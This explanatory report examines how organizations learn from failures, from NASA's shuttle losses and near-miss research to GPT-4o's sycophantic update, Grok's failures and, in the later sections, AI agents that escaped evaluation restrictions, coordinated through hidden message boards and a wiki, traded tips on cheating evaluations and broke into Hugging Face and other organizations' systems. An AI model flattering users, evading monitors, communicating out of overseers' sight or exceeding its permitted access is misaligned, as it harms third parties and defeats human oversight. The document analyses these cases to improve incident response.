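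NASA had meanwhile loosened its rules. Until 2007, managers had to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones, but the new policy asked for them only at the end. A space mission can last many years and go through several managers, so the person who closes it down may never have met the person who made the early design decisions. NASA also breaks up teams soon after launch. In 2009, its chief engineer wrote to the centers asking teams to record lessons while their memories were fresh, but he later acknowledged that the letter had made no measurable difference.

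Centers with more funding didn't necessarily record more lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Glenn, because some of its money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency. The number of lessons is also a poor measure of their value.

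The chief engineer reasonably defended the database as one tool among several and worth its cost, $782,000 in 2011. NASA's policy was also to build lessons into its standards and training, and an engineer who follows an up-to-date design standard can benefit from an old failure without searching for it. But six of the ten centers didn't link their lessons to their management or engineering standards, so lessons often didn't reach engineers this way.

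### Challenger and Columbia

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticized NASA for using the lessons database only occasionally. The larger problem the board found concerned an accident that everyone at NASA remembered, so a better search engine wouldn't have solved it.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets after the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the *normalization of deviance*.

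In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, and another seven astronauts died. The shuttle's original design requirements said that the tank shouldn't shed debris. Yet the board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable images. As with the O-rings, each safe landing made the problem look more like a routine maintenance issue.

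The clearest warning came three months before Columbia's launch, when foam from the same area of the tank hit another shuttle's booster and dented it. Managers ordered a study of the foam loss but launched two more missions, including Columbia's, before it was finished. During Columbia's flight, the mission team's leader wrote in an email that the rationale for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is". Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing in orbit couldn't get managers to pursue their requests. In the board's view, these engineers, like those who opposed Challenger's launch, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

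NASA redesigned the booster joint after the Challenger accident, and no shuttle was lost to a leaking joint again. The official inquiry had also called for a more independent safety organization, but the Columbia board found that NASA's changes fell short of this because safety staff still depended on the programs they oversaw for much of their funding. NASA also continued to treat lucky escapes as proof of safety after Challenger.

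The managers had some reason to be reassured by earlier flights, since a safe flight is some evidence that a problem isn't deadly. The board knew of six earlier flights on which foam had come off the part of the tank that shed it on Columbia. If each loss had carried a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving all six would have been under 2%, so managers could reasonably rule out a risk that large. But with a 10% chance each time, the chance of surviving all six would still have been 53%, so six safe landings weren't enough to show that the foam was safe.

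### Why near misses reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this habit of mind in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students and people who worked in the space program read about the project manager of an uncrewed spacecraft. Short of time, he had skipped a review by outside colleagues and hadn't investigated a possible design flaw. Only the ending varied. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft kept working only because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was lost.

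Participants judged the manager harshly when the mission failed. When it succeeded only by luck, they rated him about as well as when nothing had gone wrong, although the near miss had exposed the flaw he chose not to investigate. An organization that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for luck.

Dillon and Tinsley then looked at what people do after a near miss. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a forecast dust storm or stop and protect the vehicle. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They had the same information about the chance of damage as everyone else, so the earlier escapes shouldn't have changed their estimate, but the risk seems to have felt smaller to them.

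No lives or careers depended on the simulated rover, and real managers rarely know the odds so exactly. But the results match what happened with the foam, and evidence from airlines is similar. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed American carriers between 1990 and 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

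In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more comfortable with risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided, but more likely to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Madsen and NASA's Edward Rogers, that people recognized near misses more readily when their organization emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

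This gives people who write incident records an easy way to make them more useful. "The delete command failed and no data was lost" accurately describes the engineer's test run, but it would reassure almost anyone who read it. A colleague is much more likely to check the script after reading "The model tried to delete the customer database, and only a password that had expired that morning stopped it," which is just as accurate.

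## GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's repeated failures in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each had a chatbot misbehave in front of millions of people, then publicly explained what had gone wrong and what they would change. Both companies have released many updates since, so it's possible to check how well they retained the lessons.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

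By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its full postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on May 2.

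During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

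Before release, the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision its postmortem calls "the wrong call".

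OpenAI already had much of the knowledge it needed. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. People and documents held this knowledge, but it hadn't reached the routines and tools OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model.

User approval is also a poor way to detect sycophancy. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study published in Science that ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize to the other person in a conflict. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again, which would register as a success in an A/B test.

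OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some models before launch
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests, and check more carefully that models follow its published rules
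- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The postmortem gives no owner or deadline for any of these. OpenAI may have assigned them internally, but outsiders can only judge by what it released afterwards.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

The best evidence that it did came three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the new model's safety tests, gives sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. A week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had complained that it was cold, and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI was apparently testing for sycophancy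 even when it changed only the model's tone, the kind of small update that had gone wrong in April.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, compares this to how people learn to flatter less obviously when others object. If the training and testing scores miss the same kinds of flattery, the model could improve on both while its flattery becomes harder to notice.

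OpenAI then stopped publishing sycophancy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't discuss the subject, and neither do the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test on every model, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether it does, what score would block a release, or whether the later models flatter more than GPT-5 did.

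OpenAI has handled emotional reliance better. In April 2025, only researchers were working on the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for it in October, and the next month's GPT-5.1 card listed it among the standard checks before a release.

OpenAI's promise to block launches looks less reliable. It released GPT-5.1 Instant even though the model gave acceptable answers 94.5% of the time in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, down from 98.6% for the previous version, so the failure rate had roughly quadrupled. In March and August 2026, OpenAI released models that had done worse than their predecessors on self-harm tests, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. In the system cards for both releases, it promises in the same words to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing."

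This differs somewhat from the mistake of April 2025, because OpenAI was now looking for harmful answers in real conversations, where it had previously relied on whether people liked the model. It also makes these tests deliberately hard, so a worse score doesn't mean that ordinary users will often see bad answers. But OpenAI had promised to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, and here it launched anyway.

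The user experiments are also weak evidence about rare harms, as OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, an experiment with 50,000 conversations will contain about five bad ones. If the new model has bad conversations 50% more often, the experiment will contain seven or eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

Outside researchers have found that sycophancy persists across the industry. The Science study that Lee describes tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, on real requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's behavior 49 percentage points more often than people did. In about 2,000 stories from Reddit in which most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that another Stanford team retested known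 weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. These findings combine several companies' models, so they can't show whether OpenAI's own have improved. They do suggest that the industry hasn't learned much from OpenAI's public mistake.

### Three explanations from xAI

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X, where its replies are public. In the first seven months of 2025, xAI had to explain three embarrassing failures.

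| 2025 | What went wrong | xAI's explanation | What xAI did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without asking for approval | Reversed the change and pointed out that users could see the prompt |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt and got around the review process | Publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team |
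| July | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update brought back old instructions that made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones | Removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt |

xAI had its best chance of preventing the May failure because, as in February, somebody had changed the prompt without permission. But xAI had learned almost nothing from February. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led its engineering, attributed the February change to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He thought the system was working as it should, since users had spotted the change and xAI had reversed it. His explanation blamed an individual, which a blameless review avoids, and it wouldn't protect xAI from the next new employee. British hospitals dealt with a similar problem by barring doctors from giving spinal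 chemotherapy until they were on a register.

After May, xAI promised a proper control, but it didn't prevent the July failure, which happened in a different way. xAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone evaded review this time. Neither a reviewer reading the current prompt nor a member of the public reading the published version would necessarily have known that other code was adding old instructions to it.

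Publishing Grok's prompt did reveal one possible warning sign. Shortly before the July failure, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line once the scandal broke. xAI blamed the old instructions for the failure, so the new line may not have mattered much, but the episode shows that publishing a prompt achieves little unless someone examines each change before it takes effect.

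The monitoring failure is harder to excuse. xAI had promised a team specifically to handle bad answers that automated systems missed, yet the faulty update ran for 16 hours while Grok posted in public.

A week later, xAI had to fix a related problem. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and sometimes answered "Hitler". Removing the old code had not removed the posts, so the July failure helped cause the next one. In November 2025, Grok flattered Musk, telling users that he was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok.

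The most serious repeat came around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children, many of which appeared on X. xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reviewing changes to the prompt couldn't have prevented this, because people were misusing an image-editing feature. But the images were on the company's own social network for days, so the promised monitoring failed a second time. The misuse was also easy to predict and test for, since people had been using other AI tools to undress women in photographs for years.

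xAI's fixes in 2025 mostly addressed the nearest cause: the unauthorized edit, then the old code. OpenAI also asked why its release process had let a bad model through, which is why its lesson had a better chance of catching a failure with a different cause. Grok needed a test of the whole system, with the model, the prompt and all the surrounding code running together, before each update went live.

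### Turning a failure into an automatic test

Georgetown Law (2025) summarizes the process OpenAI described for its mental health work: define the problem, start measuring it, validate the approach, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. A company that wants a release test for sycophancy needs a similar process.

A test for flattery first needs a definition clear enough that two people reading the same answer would usually agree on whether it is flattering. "Too nice" is too vague. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a more useful definition from Anthropic, which checked whether its model Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

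Next, the company collects prompts that are likely to produce the failure, preferably from conversations where it has already happened. For example, a user might say he wants to put his savings into a hopeless business. Another AI model usually grades the answers, and people check a sample of the grades.

Then someone has to set a threshold. Suppose the current model flatters users in 5% of cases, and the company tests each new model on 400 prompts and blocks it if it flatters in more than 7% of them. A new model that is no worse than the current one has only about a 3% chance of failing by chance. One that flatters twice as often will almost always fail. But a model that truly flatters in 7% of cases, 40% more often than the current one, will pass slightly more than half the time. A stricter threshold would catch more of these models but also block more good ones, and testing on more prompts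 would help reduce both kinds of error.

Finally, the release software has to block any model that fails the test unless a named person approves an exception. The lesson is then a built-in safeguard, like a syringe that doesn't fit a spinal needle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind for other failures. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and OpenAI checked that it resisted the tricks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also built one new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

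### What the tests miss

Sycophancy takes many forms, and a test written to catch one can miss the others. A model that gives an honest opinion of a business plan may still give in when the user argues. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough pushback could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The university says companies have made substantial changes since that study. But BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandoned established climate science under similar pressure.

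OpenAI's own figures also show that a model can pass a flattery test and still encourage lonely people to depend on it. On August 15, 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5's warmer personality and reported no rise in sycophancy. The version of GPT-5 dated that day later scored 68.8% on the emotional reliance test, while the October version scored 98.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the August version, because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly.

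An average can also hide a failure. In the Anthropic study that Willison quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. With a 10% threshold for the whole set, Claude would have passed despite the higher rates on those two topics.

Models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, up from 2.8% for the previous model.

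Even a good test needs someone to maintain it. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, and the test is no longer useful for comparing them. OpenAI retired two older tests of whether attackers could insert instructions into material a model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That makes sense if newer tests cover the same attacks, but otherwise the company has removed the check that would detect the old failure if it came back.

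Tests can also give wrong scores. Nineteen days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test that the company had misconfigured. People who know a test well can spot an implausible score more easily, but they are often the first to move on. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that the team of about 14 people who had shaped OpenAI's models' personalities and worked on sycophancy was joining a larger group, and that the team's founder was leaving to start a new project inside the company. Two months later, Wired reported that a leader of OpenAI's mental health safety research was leaving the company.

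A safety test can keep running after the people who wrote it leave. But when a new model narrowly fails a few days before launch, the person now in charge has to decide whether the model or the test is at fault. If nobody remembers why the threshold is 7%, that person will be tempted to blame the test. One precaution is to keep a copy of the model that caused the original incident and run the test on it from time to time. If the GPT-4o update of April 2025 ever passes OpenAI's sycophancy test, the test no longer works, and a successor can find that out without asking the person who wrote it.

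## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their restrictions and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had noticed similar behavior more than six weeks earlier. Others had investigated it two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. When OpenAI opened a security incident six days before the breach, the people leading the response apparently didn't know what their colleagues had seen.

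Nearly all the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. In a 38-page technical report published on August 26, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, says "should have" rather than "could have."

### Who knew what

During training runs in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. By May 26, some had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, "an internal team" saw both an agent using this improvised message board and some of the unapproved internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or state whether it wrote anything down, whom it told, or whether it tried to stop the run.

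On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A second group at OpenAI now knew about the message board, and the company had a record of at least the alert. The report gives no reason for the advice and doesn't mention any contact with the team that had seen the same thing in May. The responders seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before.

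The agents kept going, and late on July 4 their heavy use crashed the service. On July 5, the Sunday of a holiday weekend, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and canceled the agents' credentials. The next day, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used.

But the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Other responders had identified it eight days earlier while investigating a single alert. The rebuilt service no longer contained the agents' messages, so anyone who hadn't already seen them would have had to know to look in the stored copy.

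OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Neither document explains who approved the restart or what they had been told about the events of May and June. By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, but they saw the connection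 only when they compared what they had.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility, credited its security team with discovering the activity, and described a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Neither this statement nor the updates OpenAI added on July 28 and 29 mentioned the May observation, the June alert or the July 5 incident. A company can't be expected to know its full history one day after such a discovery, but a reader at another AI company would have concluded from the July statement that they should check for a software flaw. The August report showed that they should also check whether their own staff had already seen something similar and not acted on it.

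### Unrecognized, or nobody's job?

OpenAI may have had the warnings on record without anyone recognizing them as one problem. Or people may have recognized the problem but had no duty to tell anyone else. A company needs a better way to search its records in the first case and rules about reporting in the second.

The failure to connect the warnings is easy to understand because the problem looked different each time. In May it was odd behavior during training, which researchers usually handle, in June it was a network alert, and in July it was a crashed service with a security hole. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that such behavior doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories."

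The response on July 5 and 6 also makes sense for people who believed they had a software problem. They closed the hole, told the vendor and resumed work. If they had known that agents in separate training runs had been doing similar things since May, they would have had reason to suspect the models too. They would have been right, and updating the service couldn't remove a habit the models had learned. The agents that built the new message board on July 8 had been trained while the first one existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions.

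This explanation fits the June alert less well. Those responders knew which evaluation was involved, that its agents were communicating, and that they were moving through the network, but decided this was tolerable. Perhaps the absence of visible damage reassured them, as it reassured people in the near-miss experiments. The May observation also may not have been recorded at all. OpenAI writes only that a team "observed" the activity, and people don't always record what they observe. The engineer who had a near miss, for example, told two colleagues about it over lunch.

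OpenAI's promised changes are the best evidence that nobody had a clear duty to escalate. The company said it would define which behaviors staff must escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run, which it wouldn't need to do if these were already settled.

OpenAI did have general rules. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI expects managers to "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways." Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting and responding to critical safety incidents. But these rules don't help much if a researcher sees one agent leave a note for another and can't tell whether that is an "issue", let alone a critical incident.

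The most likely account combines the two explanations. In May, people saw something strange but had no rule that made it reportable. In June, responders understood much of what was happening but misjudged the danger. In July, leaders repaired the software without knowing the history. The best test of this account would be anything the May team wrote at the time. If the team filed a ticket that the July responders never found, OpenAI's main problem was finding existing records, but if team members only discussed the matter among themselves, the knowledge was never written down. As of August 26, OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

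### The wiki

A less innocent possibility is that some people recognized the problem and others discouraged them from talking about it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate episode in which OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant programming wiki, as another message board. They made more than 15,000 edits over about two months and swapped tips on cheating in their evaluations.

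A human moderator had noticed the activity by June 2 and began cleaning up, according to Willison's timeline, which is based on a report by independent researchers. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests someone at the company had found out and shut the agents down.

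OpenAI confirmed the episode only in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say when it had learned about the wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

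These employees were anonymous, and they described pressure not to tell outsiders, which is different from failing to tell OpenAI's own incident responders. But staff who believe a subject is sensitive will probably also discuss it with fewer colleagues. The wiki kept a public, dated record of what agents were doing in May and June, so outsiders could reconstruct the episode without asking anyone at OpenAI.

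### Safeguards that stopped short of the evaluation

People in one part of OpenAI had also learned a relevant lesson when another model escaped its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before OpenAI's July announcement, the company described pausing that unreleased model, which had also posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The blog thezvi praised OpenAI for keeping the model offline while it built new safeguards. OpenAI deliberately left those safeguards out of the July evaluation because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

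OpenAI also had monitoring software that read the visible reasoning of its internal coding agents and flagged suspicious plans, but it didn't run this software on the July evaluations. AiNews reports that over about five months the software sent roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers and did better than employees at raising concerns.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring." OpenAI answered that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. It presumably considered the evaluation low-risk because the environment was sealed. Delangue's criticism still seems fair, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could break into systems.

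### What the outside reviewers could see

The independent review can't establish who knew what either. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' side of the incident in detail. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

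OpenAI had limited the review to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the May events, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read were from July 7 or later. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation. METR didn't see the company's report before it came out and couldn't check its claims. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from METR's text, but METR states that, as far as it knows, the text discloses every important deletion.

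METR acknowledges that it worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion." Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

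That comparison is too harsh when applied to the agents' behavior, since OpenAI handed over more than 1,000 full transcripts. It is more accurate for the staff's behavior, because no outsider has published an examination of the tickets, chat messages or on-call notes from May, June and early July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the instructions it gave the agents and included less direct evidence than Hugging Face had in its own postmortem. The missing account of the June 27 decision is a bigger gap for preventing a repeat. A blameless review doesn't need to name the on-call staff, but it should explain what they knew, what they thought would happen and what rule they were following. Etsy asks its engineers for this information. Press summaries have made the events even less clear. The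 Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew about the problem in late May, but the trouble was that only one team knew.

### What OpenAI promised to change

After the breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened security across its research systems. It also promised to revise its incident response plan. The table compares the main changes with what the July responders lacked.

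| Change | Status in August 2026 | Would it have brought the May observation to the July responders? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including unapproved coordination between agents | In development | Probably, if the May team knew about the list |
| Named teams that must join each response | Promised | Possibly, if someone who knew about May was on one of them |
| Clear authority to stop a run or approve a restart | Promised | Only if that person asked about earlier events |
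| A pause if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | In use | No |
| Automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning during training and evaluations | In use for the most capable models | Possibly, if it had raised an alert in May and someone had connected it to July |

The list of behaviors comes first in time, and most of the rest depends on it. It would have turned a strange observation in May into a case with a severity level and someone responsible for it. Named teams could then have brought that case into the July response, because the alignment researchers who understood the agents' behavior would have been working with the security staff who understood the software.

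The 30-minute rule, which gets the most attention, addresses a different failure. Under the rule, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

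The 30-minute rule might have changed the outcome on June 27. The responders that day had confirmed the activity was real, so they couldn't have called it a false alarm. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on, as the Columbia board wanted. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, and the June alert might not have qualified. OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents never raised an alert at its highest level in those five months. If the new system is similar, staff will rarely have to use the rule, and an observation like the one in May could stay well below the threshold.

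None of the promised changes explicitly requires responders to search for earlier reports when they open an incident, so OpenAI could have a complete file of early warnings and still restart an evaluation without reading it. Such a requirement would be easy to add. Had it existed on July 5, someone would have had to ask whether anybody had seen agents misuse this service before, and check the June alert, before anyone could approve a restart.

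### Do the changes work?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would be useful, but OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident it had used to improve them, and a different failure would be a harder test. Even by OpenAI's estimate, the monitors would have given responders about a day, whereas someone who promptly passed on the May observation could have given them more than a month.

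The monitoring also depends on models revealing their plans in their reasoning. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its next model, Astra, could reveal about misbehavior. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company under pressure to save money could be tempted to narrow the coverage again, particularly after a few years without incidents, when some of the people who remember July 2026 have left.

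OpenAI's August publications don't report a drill, or a real alert, in which staff used the 30-minute rule to stop a run. More evidence is available on reporting by employees. On September 16, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases of unexpected or worrying model behavior. One case was the message board that agents had built during training.

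*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's process for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer. Employees who argue for disclosing a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

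This process would have given the May team somewhere to send its observation. But it is mainly designed to decide what to tell the public, and a case on its way to publication won't necessarily reach the people running next week's evaluation. Six business days is also a long time in an incident like this one, where the agents finished breaking into Hugging Face less than six business days after the restart on July 7.

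The six cases also show that information had moved slowly before. The earliest dated from October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, but OpenAI wrote that it had observed all six behaviors in the previous six months. If both accounts are right, nobody at OpenAI noticed the October incident until mid-March at the earliest.

Other evidence from September is less encouraging. OpenAI's revised plan is supposed to settle who decides whether to notify people affected by an incident. But a retired developer who hosts six of the wikis that the agents had used, including DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners. It may have written to the people who run the individual wikis, but the operator of DseWiki, who had spent hours cleaning up after the agents, couldn't be reached for comment.

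In October, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they came just as the company was asking employees to flag more problems and to appeal when a manager overruled them. The number of cases staff flag over the following year would be an early sign of whether they trust the new process, although a low number could mean either few problems or frightened staff, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

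The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

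OpenAI could also test the weakest step, which is getting earlier reports to the staff who need them. One team could report a harmless, made-up observation about an agent. Six weeks later, different staff could respond to a related alert in a drill. If they restart the evaluation without finding the report, they still haven't learned the lesson from May.

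## How one lab's disclosure led others to search their own records

A company that keeps its transcripts can find incidents that its staff missed at the time. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own past evaluations, and by the end of the next day it had found three incidents that it had not noticed before.

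Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic hadn't known about any of the incidents, and neither had the two organizations it managed to contact before publishing the report on July 30.

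Nobody knew about these incidents, so nobody could have reported them or mentioned them to a colleague. Hospitals can also find unnoticed incidents in patients' charts, as the nurse at Massachusetts General did.

### Choosing what to look for

OpenAI's July statement described agents that had used an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment. If Anthropic had searched its records only for similar escapes, it would have missed all three incidents, because its models didn't have to break out. Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations, had provided the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no connection.

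Anthropic had asked more broadly whether Claude had reached the internet from any environment that should have been sealed, which could reveal the same kind of failure with a different cause.

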